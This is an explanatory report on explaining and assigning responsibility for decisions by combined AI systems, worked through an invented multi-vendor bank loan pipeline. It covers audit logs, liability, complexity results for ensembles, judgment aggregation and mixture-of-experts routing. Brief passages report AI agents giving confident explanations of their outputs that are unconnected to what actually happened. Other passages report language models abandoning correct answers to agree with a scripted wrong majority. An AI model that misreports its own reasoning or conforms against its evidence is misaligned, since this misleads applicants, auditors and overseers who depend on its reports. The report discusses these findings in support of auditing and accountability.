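# Explaining and assigning responsibility for decisions produced by combined AI systems

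## What is a combined AI system, and what does it mean to explain one or answer for it?

A combined AI system is one whose output depends on two or more models, or parts of models. These may vote on an answer or pass work along a chain, or a router may pick which one handles a given request. When such a system refuses someone a loan, the applicant can ask why, and a regulator or court can ask who must answer for it. People already ask these questions about single models, often without getting a good answer, so we need to distinguish the difficulties that come from combining models from those that already exist in a single large model.

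Engineers more often use the term "compound AI systems". *The shift from models to compound AI systems* (Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues, 2024) defines these as systems that use several interacting components, which may include repeated calls to a model, a search tool or other software. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025), a survey of the field, notes that researchers use the phrase almost interchangeably with "multi-agent systems" and "language model pipelines". "Combined AI system" has a slightly different scope. It excludes a lone model with a search engine attached, because only one model contributes to the decision, but includes a single network that contains many sub-networks, which Zaharia and colleagues' definition would count as just a model. A component is any separately identifiable part, such as a voting model, a router or an agent.

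### Four ways of joining models

In an ensemble, several models answer the same question, and a simple rule combines their answers by averaging or voting. For example, three models might each estimate the chance that a borrower will default, and the system takes the mean. Each model outputs only a number or a label such as "refuse". One firm usually trains and owns all the models. A similar method takes a vote among repeated answers from a single model. Zaharia and colleagues describe how, for one of its benchmark results, Google's Gemini produced 32 answers to each question, and the system returned the most common one if enough of them agreed.

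A mixture-of-experts model (MoE) looks like one model from the outside, but many of its layers contain a set of sub-networks called experts. A small learned router sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of them. The token "overdraft" might go to experts 3 and 17 in one layer and to a different pair in the next. The parts pass each other activations, which are long lists of numbers that people can't interpret without further analysis. One developer normally trains the router and experts together and owns them all.

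A model router is software that chooses between complete models, sending a routine question to a small, cheap model and a hard one to a large, expensive model. The chosen model receives the whole request and writes the reply. Saving money is a large part of the appeal. According to Zaharia and colleagues, FrugalGPT, an early research system of this sort, could match the quality of the best language model service while cutting costs by up to 90 per cent. The models often belong to different companies, and the router may belong to yet another company or to the customer.

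In the last kind, the multi-agent pipeline, several AI agents (language models with tools and some freedom to plan their own steps) divide a task and pass instructions and results to one another. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a planner agent breaks up the task and stores interim results in a shared memory, while an executor agent fetches data from outside. Agents mostly exchange text, which a person can read.

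Ownership is often most divided in these pipelines. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists separate suppliers for the underlying language model, the tools, the building platform and the finished agent, as well as the business that deploys it. Even a single agent may carry instructions from several of them. *Position is Power* (2025), a study of the standing instructions that companies attach to language models, points out that each organisation in the chain can add its own instructions, often without the others knowing.

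### A loan system built from several firms' parts

The example throughout is an invented bank. An applicant uploads payslips, bank statements and a tax return. An agent from one company, the reading agent, summarises the income, debts and employment shown in the documents. Three scoring models from a second company each take those figures and return "approve" or "refuse", and the majority wins. An agent from a third company, the checking agent, compares the summary with the vote and the bank's lending rules, and either clears the file or passes it to a member of staff. The bank then issues the decision in its own name.

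The bank also runs a router just after the reading agent. It sends unusual files, such as those of applicants with income from abroad, to a large mixture-of-experts language model from a fourth company, which scores them in place of the three voters. The bank's system therefore includes all four kinds of combination.

Suppose the reading agent records a monthly income of £2,400 where the payslips show £3,400. Two of the three scoring models vote to refuse. The checking agent finds that the vote fits the summary and the lending rules, and clears the file. The bank sends the letter.

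Banks buy AI like this, though perhaps not in exactly this arrangement. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that three quarters of the British financial firms surveyed already used AI, and that a third of all uses came from outside suppliers. Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* reported that the share from outside suppliers had been 17 per cent in 2022, and that nearly half of the firms using AI had only a "partial understanding" of it. In 2026 the Bank of England said adoption was moving into credit risk assessment.

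No company in the example sees the whole process. The reading company sees the documents but not the score. The scoring company receives figures but cannot tell if one of them is wrong. The bank sees the outcome and whatever its suppliers share. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why a regulated firm may be unaware of a risk in what it has bought. Suppliers keep knowledge to themselves, probably for commercial reasons. A supplier may not know that it has created a risk, or the risk may arise only when the parts interact. In the loan system, such an interaction would occur if the reading agent left the income field blank when earnings were irregular and the scoring models treated a blank as zero. Each convention is defensible alone, but together they would cause the system to refuse every freelancer.

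### Explanation, auditability, accountability and liability

The refusal letter can lead to four demands. An explanation is an account of why the system gave this output for this input, in a form that someone can check or use. Auditability means that an outsider can reconstruct and check how the decision was made. Accountability means that an identified person or organisation must answer for the decision and bear the consequences. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm.

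Writers often conflate these concepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that people often confuse responsibility with liability. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024) treats liability as a sub-concept of accountability and then uses only the word "accountability". *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the American standards institute NIST, separates "explainable and interpretable" from "accountable and transparent", but the second pair still groups two properties that can exist separately.

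Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) set a usable standard for explanation in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*. An explanation should answer at least one of these questions: what were the main factors, would changing a certain factor have changed the decision, and why did two similar cases come out differently? The bank can answer the second question without looking inside a model. It can enter an income of £3,400, run the three scoring models again and see whether the vote flips. If it does, the applicant has a true and useful explanation, even if the original run cannot be audited because the bank kept no record of it beyond the figures.

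The check is less dependable for the agents. Reed and colleagues describe a generative model's exact response as unpredictable and irreproducible, so an agent that reads the same payslips twice may summarise them differently. Asking the agent why it wrote £2,400 does not help much either, because it will produce a plausible account that, in their words, "has no necessary connection with the truth". *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of AI trading agents, recommends treating an agent's own account as a claim to test against the records.

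The reverse failure is a complete log that nobody can interpret. The bank might store every document, message, vote and software version, all protected against tampering, so that an inspector could replay the file's path from upload to letter. If the file went to the mixture-of-experts model, the log might even record which experts processed each token. The inspector still could not tell from the log why that pattern of activations led to "refuse".

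Few systems keep anything close to such a log, and Zhu and colleagues list the lack of detailed records among the main risks of agentic systems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for decisions to remain "reconstructible and verifiable by authorised parties". It gives the operator of the layer that coordinates the agents (in the loan system, the bank) the job of keeping records coherent across organisations.

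*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the record should let an auditor answer five questions: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with the rules, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. Even a detailed log can leave some of these unanswered. In one of the paper's examples, an agent queries a database, and the log shows that the call took place but omits the query and the data that came back. In another, one agent delegates a task to a second, and the log names only the second. Suppose the bank's policy requires a human to approve any refusal based on an unreadable document. If the log has no field for approvals, an auditor cannot tell whether the bank complied.

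Accountability is a relation between people or organisations. Much of the later literature adopts the definition in Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007): an actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum might be a court, a regulator or a parliament. Bovens argues that transparency alone is not enough, because publishing information does not oblige anyone to scrutinise it, so the bank would not become accountable just by putting its entire log online. The checking agent cannot be the actor, because an AI agent is not a legal person and, as IMDA puts it, cannot meaningfully be held accountable for harm.

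Nian and colleagues claim that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. This follows from their definition of accountability as an auditor's ability to determine from the record whether the system broke a rule and who was responsible. It does not follow from Bovens's definition, under which a regulator can still hold the bank accountable by summoning it, finding its answers inadequate and fining it for having no records to show.

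The Dutch tax authority's automated scoring system marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. According to Reed and colleagues, the tax authority argued that no human had personally decided to discriminate and that the fault lay in a poorly understood model. The Dutch data protection authority rejected this argument. An organisation that deploys such a system and uses its output is responsible for the result, whether or not it can explain it.

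Nian and colleagues' claim holds only as a worry about accuracy. Without a record, the consequences may fall on whoever is easiest to reach. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) notes that an organisation or official may be held accountable because they have money, can give explanations or hold a certain place in the hierarchy, without being directly responsible for the harm. The bank fits that description well, since it did not misread the payslip, though it may deserve to answer for choosing its suppliers.

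A party can be liable without being at fault or explaining its decision. Under strict liability, the injured person must prove that the defendant caused the harm (in product cases, through a defect), but not that the defendant was at fault. Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that the defendant's explanation of its own conduct is then irrelevant. If such a rule covered lending, the bank could compensate the applicant in full without ever learning why it had refused her.

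A decision can also have a good explanation and a good audit trail without anyone having a legal duty to pay compensation for it. Suppose the log proves, and everyone agrees, that the reading agent's error caused the refusal. The reading company's contract with the bank may promise accurate summaries, but the applicant did not sign it and ordinarily cannot enforce it. She may have to sue in negligence instead and show that someone took less than reasonable care.

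IMDA's working group distinguishes two obstacles to assigning blame. Sometimes all the facts are available, but it is still unclear in principle who is to blame, or in what proportions. At other times, cost, delay or trade secrecy prevents people from getting the facts. Better logs help mainly with the second obstacle. Some philosophers argue that in some cases nobody is to blame.

### What the combination adds

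We can sort the difficulties by imagining that a single large model from one developer replaces the whole loan system, takes in the documents and returns "refuse". Many difficulties remain, because the model is still unpredictable and cannot reliably explain its output, and the bank and the developer are still separate organisations, each with knowledge the other lacks.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described the problem of "many hands" in 1996 as the difficulty of attributing responsibility when many people contributed to an outcome. This problem can arise even without a combined system. Cooper and colleagues find it in the making of a single model, where some people frame the task and select the data, others choose the design, others train many versions and keep the best, and parts of the work often come ready-made from outside.

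The swap also removes the summary that can go wrong before scoring starts, the blank that one company writes and another misinterprets, and the router whose choice of model may decide the case. Zhu and colleagues argue more generally that explanations of the components do not together explain the system. The methods for different parts produce different kinds of output, such as a ranking of input features for one and a record of tool calls for another. An error at one step may also surface only several steps later, and a live system handles many requests at once.

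Their argument is conceptual, and the loan example both supports it and shows its limits. Even a perfectly accurate explanation of the vote would name low income as the main factor, though the applicant's income was not low. But anyone who compared the payslip with the summary would quickly find the mistake. The argument is stronger for long runs with many handovers than for a chain of three.

They also object to SHAP, a popular method that credits each input by comparing results with and without it. Without the reading agent, the loan system produces no score, so there is nothing to compare. This objection applies to chains but not to the ensemble inside the same system, because one can drop a scoring model and count the votes again, using a tie-breaking rule if the remaining two tie.

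Zaharia and colleagues take nearly the opposite view of combining components. They argue that developers cannot guarantee how a neural network will behave but can build a system around it that filters its outputs, supplies citations or verifies facts. On this view, the connections between components are an advantage. A bank can check or copy the summary that passes from the reading agent to the scoring models, while the single large model has no such point between components. The bank benefits only if it uses that opportunity. In the example, the checking agent compared the summary with the vote but did not consult the payslips.

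The difficulty of explaining a decision and of assigning responsibility for it may differ across the four kinds of combination. A mixture-of-experts model has a single owner, so although its internal routing may make a decision harder to explain, it is still clear which company built the model. In a pipeline of agents from several companies, the companies can disagree about whose mistake it was even when every message is readable.

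## Is a vote of several models harder to explain than one model?

How hard a vote is to explain depends on the type of model that is voting and the form of explanation requested. A vote looks like the easiest of the four kinds of combination to explain because its rule is simple: two of the bank's three scoring models returned "refuse", so the system refused. But the applicant wants to know which facts about her led to those two refusals.

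### Three forms of explanation

A sufficient reason is a set of input values that guarantees the decision whatever the other inputs are. Suppose the vote goes against anyone who earns £2,400 a month and owes £30,000, however long they have held their job and wherever they live. Income and debts together are a sufficient reason for the refusal. The complete file is always a sufficient reason too, but an unhelpful one, so researchers usually look for the smallest.

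The bank could instead look for the smallest change that flips the verdict, measured by the number of inputs altered. If rerunning the vote with the correct income of £3,400 flips the verdict, the smallest change is a single input. An applicant can act on this explanation more readily than on a sufficient reason, unless the input is something she can't change, such as her age.

Shapley values, the idea from game theory behind the SHAP method, give every input a share of the result. The formula works for any set N of n contributors, provided we can say what each group S of them would achieve without the rest. Call that amount v(S). The Shapley value of contributor i is

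φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ], summed over every group S that leaves out i.

The last bracket is the amount i adds by joining group S. The fraction before it is the probability that exactly the members of S have joined before i when the contributors join one at a time in random order. So the Shapley value is the average amount i adds over all possible orders. The values always add up to v(N) − v(∅), the difference between the result with all contributors and the result with none.

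A single scoring model approves an applicant if her income is adequate and either her debts are low or her job is permanent. This applicant meets all three conditions, and v is 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. The three inputs can join in six orders. Adding income changes the result to approval in the four orders where it does not come first. Low debts do so only in the order income, debts, job, and the permanent job only in the order income, job, debts. The shares are therefore two thirds for income and one sixth each for low debts and the permanent job.

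Computing Shapley values requires choosing what the model receives in place of an input that has not yet "joined". Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, compare three common choices. Baseline SHAP uses a fixed reference value. Interventional SHAP draws a replacement at random, ignoring the other inputs, so it may pair a high salary with a tax bill of zero. Conditional SHAP draws only from cases that match the inputs already known. These choices can produce different shares for the same decision by the same model, so some of the trouble with Shapley values does not come from voting.

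*Exact power indices for plurality-voting ensembles* (2026) treats the voting members, rather than the inputs, as the contributors in the formula, and other researchers treat agents this way.

### How much computing a vote adds

Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, compared how long a computer takes to explain one model with how long it takes to explain a vote of several such models. Computing time matters because a bank, for example, cannot send an explanation that it cannot compute. They call a model interpretable, for a given form of explanation, if a computer can produce that explanation efficiently. This definition does not require that people can read the model, so a decision tree with ten thousand branches qualifies.

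The table gives their results for two simple types of model. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no tests. A linear model adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a cut-off. "Polynomial" means the work grows as a fixed power of the model's size, which computers can usually manage. For the other entries in the table, no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

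| Task | One tree | Vote of trees | One linear model | Vote of linear models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check whether given inputs are a sufficient reason | Polynomial | coNP-complete | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Find the smallest change that flips the verdict | Polynomial | NP-complete | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Find the smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
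| Count the ways of filling in the other inputs that keep the verdict | Polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |
| Compute Shapley values | Polynomial | #P-hard | #P-complete | #P-hard |

In an NP-complete problem, a computer can quickly check a proposed answer but may take exponentially long to find one. In a coNP-complete problem, it can quickly check a counterexample. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are one level higher, because even checking a proposed answer is coNP-hard. #P problems involve counting the solutions instead of finding one, and most researchers think they are even harder.

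For trees, the problem in every row gets harder when several models vote. To test a sufficient reason in one tree, a program follows the branches that agree with the fixed inputs and checks whether they all end in the same verdict. A vote of a hundred trees has no single set of branches to follow. For linear models, the problems in the last two rows are already hard with one model. Bassan and colleagues show that if the weights are small whole numbers, these problems become manageable for one linear model but remain hard for a vote of many.

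For neural networks, explaining a vote is never in a harder class than explaining one network, because several networks placed side by side, with a final layer that counts their votes, form a single network that gives the same answers. Explaining one network is already hard on every row, however. The bank would gain nothing on this measure by replacing three small neural networks with one large one.

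Bassan and colleagues prove that making the members smaller does not fix the problem, even when every member has a small constant size. For example, a long rule might say "approve if any of these conditions holds", where each condition mentions only three inputs. Determining whether such a rule approves everybody is a classic hard problem. A vote with suitable weights can represent this rule, using a tiny tree for each condition. Each tree is trivial to explain, so all of the difficulty comes from combining them.

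That construction uses many members, but with linear models, two are enough. To check that income and debts suffice for a refusal by one linear model, the bank sets each remaining input separately to the value that most favours approval and sees whether the total still falls short. With two linear models, the value that favours approval by one may favour refusal by the other, so the bank can no longer settle each input separately and may have to search through combinations.

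The proof in the appendix uses this conflict. An applicant's file contains yes-or-no inputs, each worth a whole number of points if the answer is yes. One model approves if the total is below a target T, and the other approves if it is above T. Bassan and colleagues count a tie as approval, so the pair refuses only when both models refuse, which happens only when the total is exactly T. An applicant who answers no to everything scores zero and is approved. The pair would also approve every other possible applicant unless some selection of the points adds up to exactly T. Deciding whether such a selection exists is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete. With points of 3, 5, 9 and 14 and a target of 16, there are only 16 selections to check, and none works. With 60 inputs, there are more than a billion billion selections.

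The tie rule is not essential, because adding a third model that always approves would turn the pair into an ordinary majority of three with the same verdicts. The same two models also give the result for the smallest change. The paper's opening summary goes slightly further than its proofs when it says that two linear models are enough for every form of explanation. The proof for the smallest sufficient reason uses five, while counting and Shapley values are hard with one.

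A vote of only a few decision trees is much easier to explain. Every file ends up in one leaf (an end point) of each tree, so three trees with 50 leaves each allow at most 125,000 combinations of leaves, which a computer can check one by one. A hundred such trees allow about 10¹⁷⁰. Bassan and colleagues show that with a fixed number of trees, every task in the table takes polynomial time except finding the smallest sufficient reason, which is hard even for one tree. A program can still find a sufficient reason that would stop being sufficient if any input were removed. Bassan and colleagues recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones where explanation matters.

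These are worst cases that a lender may never meet. Subset-sum is hard only when the numbers are large. If a credit scorecard awards between 0 and 100 points per answer, a program can keep a table of the possible totals so far and extend it one answer at a time. With ten yes-or-no inputs, there are only 1,024 combinations of answers, so a program can check them all. For larger tree ensembles, researchers translate the trees into logical formulas and use general-purpose solvers, which produce exact explanations but may be slow.

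### Averaged scores and cut-offs

Data scientists can routinely compute Shapley values for ensembles of hundreds of trees because they usually explain an averaged or summed score rather than the yes-or-no verdict. Their practice therefore doesn't contradict the bottom row of the table.

The Shapley formula is a weighted sum of differences between values of v. If v is the average of three models' scores, each difference is the average of the three models' differences, so the final value is the average of their Shapley values. Mathematicians call this property additivity, or linearity when it covers weighted sums. It lets one explain each model separately and combine the results.

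TreeSHAP, the standard method for tree ensembles, relies on this when it explains each tree separately and adds up the results. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) introduced it with a fast method for a single tree. A naive program would run every subset of the inputs down the tree separately. TreeSHAP sends all the subsets down together and records, for each subset size, what proportion reaches each branch. According to *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), this cuts the work from the order of TLM2ᴹ steps to TLD², where T is the number of trees, L the number of leaves per tree, D the maximum depth and M the number of inputs. With 30 inputs and trees six levels deep, the reduction is a factor of nearly 900 million. *TreeGrad-Ranker* (2026) reports that a later version, Linear TreeShap, takes on the order of LD steps per tree.

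The additivity no longer holds when votes are counted. Suppose models A and B approve an applicant exactly when her income is adequate, and model C approves her exactly when her job is permanent. She has both an adequate income and a permanent job, and is compared with someone who has neither.

| | Share due to income | Share due to permanent job |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 0 |
| Model B | 1 | 0 |
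| Model C | 0 | 1 |
| Average of the three models | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Majority vote | 1 | 0 |

The fourth row correctly explains the proportion of models that approve, but not the verdict. Sufficient income alone gets two votes, which is enough for the loan, while a permanent job alone gets one vote and doesn't change the verdict. An applicant with too little income who read the averaged explanation might find a permanent job, reapply, and be refused again.

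Marzouk and colleagues prove that computing time also depends on whether the output is a score or a class such as "refuse". Under the baseline and interventional choices, Shapley values for tree ensembles can be computed in polynomial time for a score, but are intractable for a class. Marzouk and colleagues describe this as a difference between soft voting, where members contribute scores, and hard voting, where they contribute classes. Bassan and colleagues say that their hardness results cover soft voting too. The two claims are compatible because Bassan and colleagues' system averages the members' scores and then applies a cut-off to get a yes or a no, so its output is still a class.

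The difficulty comes from applying a cut-off to a sum, which a vote and a single linear model both do. Before the cut-off is applied, an input's Shapley value is its weight times the difference between the applicant's figure and the average figure, but computing the value after the cut-off is #P-complete.

The bank could therefore make its ensemble easy to explain by averaging the three models' scores, running TreeSHAP on the average (if the models are tree-based), and telling the applicant her score and the pass mark. She would learn accurately what lowered her score, but not which facts were enough to cause the rejection or what she could change to get approved.

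### A majority for each reason but not for the loan

Another problem concerns the conclusions each model reaches before it votes, and computing power does not help with it. Suppose the scoring company upgrades its models. Each now also receives data about the uploaded files, judges whether the income is sufficient and whether the documents are genuine, and approves the loan only if both answers are yes.

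| | Income sufficient? | Documents genuine? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Yes | Yes | Approve |
| Model B | Yes | No | Refuse |
| Model C | No | Yes | Refuse |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Refuse |

Even when every model is consistent, the majority can accept both conditions for a loan and still refuse the loan. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) traces it to Kornhauser and Sager's 1986 work on courts, with forerunners as early as 1922. In the standard version, most judges believe there was a valid contract and most believe the defendant broke it, yet most find the defendant not liable.

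Could a cleverer voting rule avoid this? In 2002 Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that none can if it is to meet four conditions, a result that founded the formal study of judgment aggregation, as *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments* (2026) recounts. The conditions are these:

- The rule works for every combination of judgments that the members might hold, as long as each member is consistent and has a view on every statement (universal domain).
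- All members count equally, so swapping two members' judgments makes no difference (anonymity).
- The group's judgment on a statement depends only on the members' judgments on that statement, and in the same way for every statement (systematicity).
- The group's own judgments are consistent and cover every statement (collective rationality).

The theorem applies to two or more members who judge at least two premises and a conclusion that requires both. For three members, the table contains nearly the whole proof. Two models accept "the income is sufficient", two accept "the documents are genuine" and two accept "refuse". Anonymity means that only the number of models matters, and systematicity means that the same number must have the same effect on each statement. The system must therefore accept all three statements or reject all three. If it accepts them, it refuses a loan that passes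 both tests, and if it rejects them, it approves a loan that fails both.

A designer who wants consistent reasons must therefore give something up, most naturally systematicity. The bank could have the models vote on each of the two tests and derive the verdict from the results, which researchers call the premise-based procedure. The system would then approve this loan even though two of its three models would refuse it. *A general method for deciding about logically constrained issues* (2010) points out that any conclusion that wins a direct vote also wins under the premise-based procedure, but not the other way round. The bank would therefore approve every loan it approves now, plus some more.

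*Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2014) notes that the procedure also works only if the answers to the tests determine the verdict. This is a serious restriction in lending, where a low income may be acceptable if the debts are tiny. And a model that returns only a score gives the bank no separate tests to vote on.

The bank could instead stop requiring a collective view on every statement. In the conclusion-based procedure, the models vote only on the verdict, as they do in the bank's original system. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) grants that this is perhaps enough in law but calls it unacceptable for judgment aggregation in general. The system then has a verdict but no reasons of its own to put in the letter. The bank could also accept a statement only if more than two thirds of the models accept it, which with three models means all of them. This restores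 consistency, but in the example the system would reach no view on income, documents or the verdict, and a member of staff would have to decide.

Giving up only anonymity does not help. With two premises and a conclusion like these, the only rule that meets the other conditions is to copy one particular model every time, so the bank would pay for two models it ignores.

The remaining option is to prevent the awkward combinations from arising. The bank might run one document check and make all three models accept its result. The models could then differ only about income, so the majority would always be consistent. But a mistake in the document check would affect all three votes, and the bank presumably bought three models so that they would not all make the same mistake.

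The bank can still explain the original refusal truthfully by writing that one model rated her income too low, another rated her documents doubtful, and a change in either rating would have won her the loan. It would be false to write that "our system found your income insufficient", because most of the models rated it sufficient. The dilemma is a problem for explanations that treat the ensemble as a single reasoner. Pettit later drew a different lesson, that a group which keeps its collective judgments consistent can be an agent with responsibilities of its own.

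### Members that agree for different reasons

Models B and C refused the same applicant on different grounds, and real models can differ in the same way. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, compared pairs of models that made identical predictions, in 93,510 comparisons across 24 datasets. In 35.4 per cent of cases, the two models' Shapley values ranked the inputs substantially differently (a rank correlation below 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement). Models of the same type mostly agreed, while tree-based and linear models differed most from each other. In the paper's example, both types rate a defendant as high risk, but the main factor is prior convictions in one model's explanation and age in the other's.

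If two models gave the same verdict on every possible input, the Shapley values of their verdicts would be the same, because the formula depends only on those verdicts. The models in the study agreed only on the cases in the data, and could differ in their scores and on combinations of inputs that the data did not contain. Even so, the bank would be in the same position, because it too can compare its models only on the files it has.

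Using models of the same type does not guarantee that their explanations agree either. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 neural networks that differed only in random aspects of training, such as the starting weights or the order of the data. Networks with nearly equal accuracy sometimes gave the same answer for the same case but relied on different inputs, according to four explanation methods. On tables of figures, the starting weights generally had the largest effect. The scoring company could therefore change the reasons for a refusal by retraining a model, even if the decision stayed the same.

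In a panel of language models, each model can also give written reasons for its answer. Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, gave seven companies' models the same 1,946 transcripts of calls between firms and financial analysts, and asked for scores with short justifications. The models agreed well on how positive each call was, with an average rank correlation of 0.85. The justifications for those scores had an average similarity of only 0.69, on a measure where 1 means the same meaning. That figure is hard to interpret, since two people who fully agree may stress different passages. In a clearer example from the study, managers of the retailer Best Buy discussed import tariffs on a call. OpenAI's model cited the tariffs and scored the call 0.75 for political risk, while Alibaba's model also mentioned them but gave a score of zero, so the two disagreed about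 whether the tariffs counted as political risk.

Averaging the seven models helped more with ranking than with the scores themselves. By a conventional standard of reliability, the averaged rankings were good enough on ten of the thirteen measures, but the averaged scores on only five. The choice of which companies' models to include would therefore affect a lender that approves everyone above a pass mark more than one that approves the best hundred applicants, because a pass mark depends on the scores themselves and not just their order.

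Reasons that differ can still be good ones. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou (2026) asked three language models to judge 84 false claims that misrepresented scientific papers, and compared the models' reasoning with that of human experts. GPT-5 correctly rejected about three quarters of the claims, but matched an expert's line of reasoning on only 32 per cent. The researchers then checked whether the unmatched reasoning was true to the cited paper and sufficient for the verdict. With these valid alternatives included, they accepted 82 per cent of GPT-5's separate lines of argument. That figure may be too high, because the three tested models also served as judges for part of this check.

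Agreement for different reasons might even be reassuring. Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient*, call it "divergent agreement" and treat it as a sign that a verdict has independent support. They had five agents decide whether to remove each of 600 online posts. The agents agreed on 142 posts, and on 118 of those they gave dissimilar reasons. Human reviewers disagreed with one another less about those 118 posts than about the other 24. The result is preliminary. All five agents ran on the same underlying model, with prompts that told them to take different viewpoints, so one would expect different reasons, and the count depends on the similarity threshold the researchers chose. Their practical advice to accept the verdict but keep all the reasons, instead of merging them into one, is still sensible.

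Shared reasons can be a warning sign. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) describes "confabulation consensus", in which many agents reach the same wrong answer by similar reasoning because they learned from the same data or influenced one another. A unanimous vote with one clear explanation would look ideal in the bank's files, but all three models could have made the same mistake.

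If the models talk before they vote, even their stated agreement becomes unreliable. Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, asked language models questions with an unspoken middle step, such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands. After a model had answered correctly, three scripted "colleagues" all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome. Depending on the model, 8 to 90 per cent of answers switched to the majority's. The researchers then used a method that translates internal activity into words to examine the models that had switched. In three of the four models, traces of the original middle step (here, Spain) were still present clearly more often than traces of an unrelated control. When the researchers hid the model's own earlier answer, this was true of all four.

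Ni and Zou avoid calling these traces beliefs, but they show that a switched vote need not mean the model has dropped the premise behind its first answer. The bank's scoring models vote without seeing one another's answers, so one model's answer cannot influence another's vote. If the bank let them discuss a file before the final vote, it would need to keep both their initial and final votes.

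## Does routing show which part of the system decided?

When three models vote, all of them contribute to the result. A router sends each request to only some parts of the system, so it seems like a log of its choices should show which part produced the decision. How informative the log is depends on whether the router sits inside a single network or between complete models.

### Routing inside one network

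A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, x, and passes it through a stack of layers that each update the list. A layer first mixes in information from other tokens, a step called attention, and then runs the token through a feed-forward network. In a mixture-of-experts model, the experts take the place of that single network. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, set out the usual procedure for one token in one layer:

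1. The router multiplies x by a learned matrix W, which gives one score per expert: s = Wx.
2. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1: gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ).
3. The layer keeps the k experts with the highest weights. Call this set T.
4. The layer's output is the weighted sum of what those experts produce: y = Σ gᵢEᵢ(x), summed over the experts in T.

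Suppose four experts get scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1. Their weights are about 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. If k is 2, the layer runs the first two experts, multiplies their outputs by 0.64 and 0.24, and adds the results. The other two don't run, so these models need little computation for their size.

The router chooses experts again for every token in every layer. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b has 24 layers with 32 experts each, and uses four experts per token in each layer. If the bank gave it a 2,000-token loan file, the model would make 48,000 routing choices and run experts 192,000 times just to read the file, even if its whole answer was the word "refuse". There are 35,960 ways to pick four experts from 32 for each choice. Each entry in a log of these choices would show only which four experts processed one token in one layer, so no entry could identify an expert that decided to refuse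 the loan.

The router's choice of an expert is also a poor guide to how much that expert influenced the output. Developers usually train the router with a penalty for using experts unevenly, since otherwise it tends to send every token to the same few experts. An expert may therefore receive a token partly because the router was trained to spread tokens around. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) add in *The Expert Strikes Back* that a selected expert can still output something close to zero. They measure an expert's contribution by the size of its weighted output, gᵢ‖Eᵢ(x)‖, instead of by the router's weight alone.

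A method called direct logit attribution goes further and measures what an expert adds to the score of a particular word. It works because each layer adds its output to a running total. At the end, the model compares that total with a stored list of numbers uₜ for each token t in its vocabulary, and the result is the token's score, or logit. A comparison with a sum splits into comparisons with its parts, so an expert's direct contribution to token t is

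Aᵢ,ₜ = gᵢEᵢ(x) · uₜ

The model rescales the total before the comparison, but the method treats that scaling as fixed, so its figures are approximate. If an expert in the last layer adds 1.5 to the score of "refuse" and 0.2 to the score of "approve", it has pushed the decision 1.3 points towards refusal.

This is much closer to what an auditor wants than a list of selected experts, but it measures only direct effects. An expert in an early layer might mark part of the applicant's income as foreign, and later layers might produce a refusal because of that mark. The early expert's direct contribution to "refuse" could then be zero even though the refusal depended on it.

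### What experts specialise in

The log would be more useful if each expert had one recognisable job. An auditor who saw that the model had relied on an "irregular income" expert would at least know where to look. Researchers disagree about whether experts specialise in this way.

Herbst and colleagues argue that experts are fine-grained task specialists. They first looked at neurons, the individual numbers computed inside an expert or an ordinary feed-forward network. They studied 12 models, some with experts and some without ("dense" models). In each, they tested how well a simple classifier, called a probe, could determine whether a token was an example of a concept using only the k most informative neurons, with k from 1 to 64. The 58 concepts covered parts of speech, code, the typesetting language LaTeX and ordinary text. If one neuron is enough, the network has a neuron more or less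 dedicated to that concept.

Single neurons did much better inside experts than inside dense networks, and the gap was wider in models that use a smaller fraction of their experts for each token. OLMoE, which uses about one billion parameters per token, beat a related dense model that uses seven billion.

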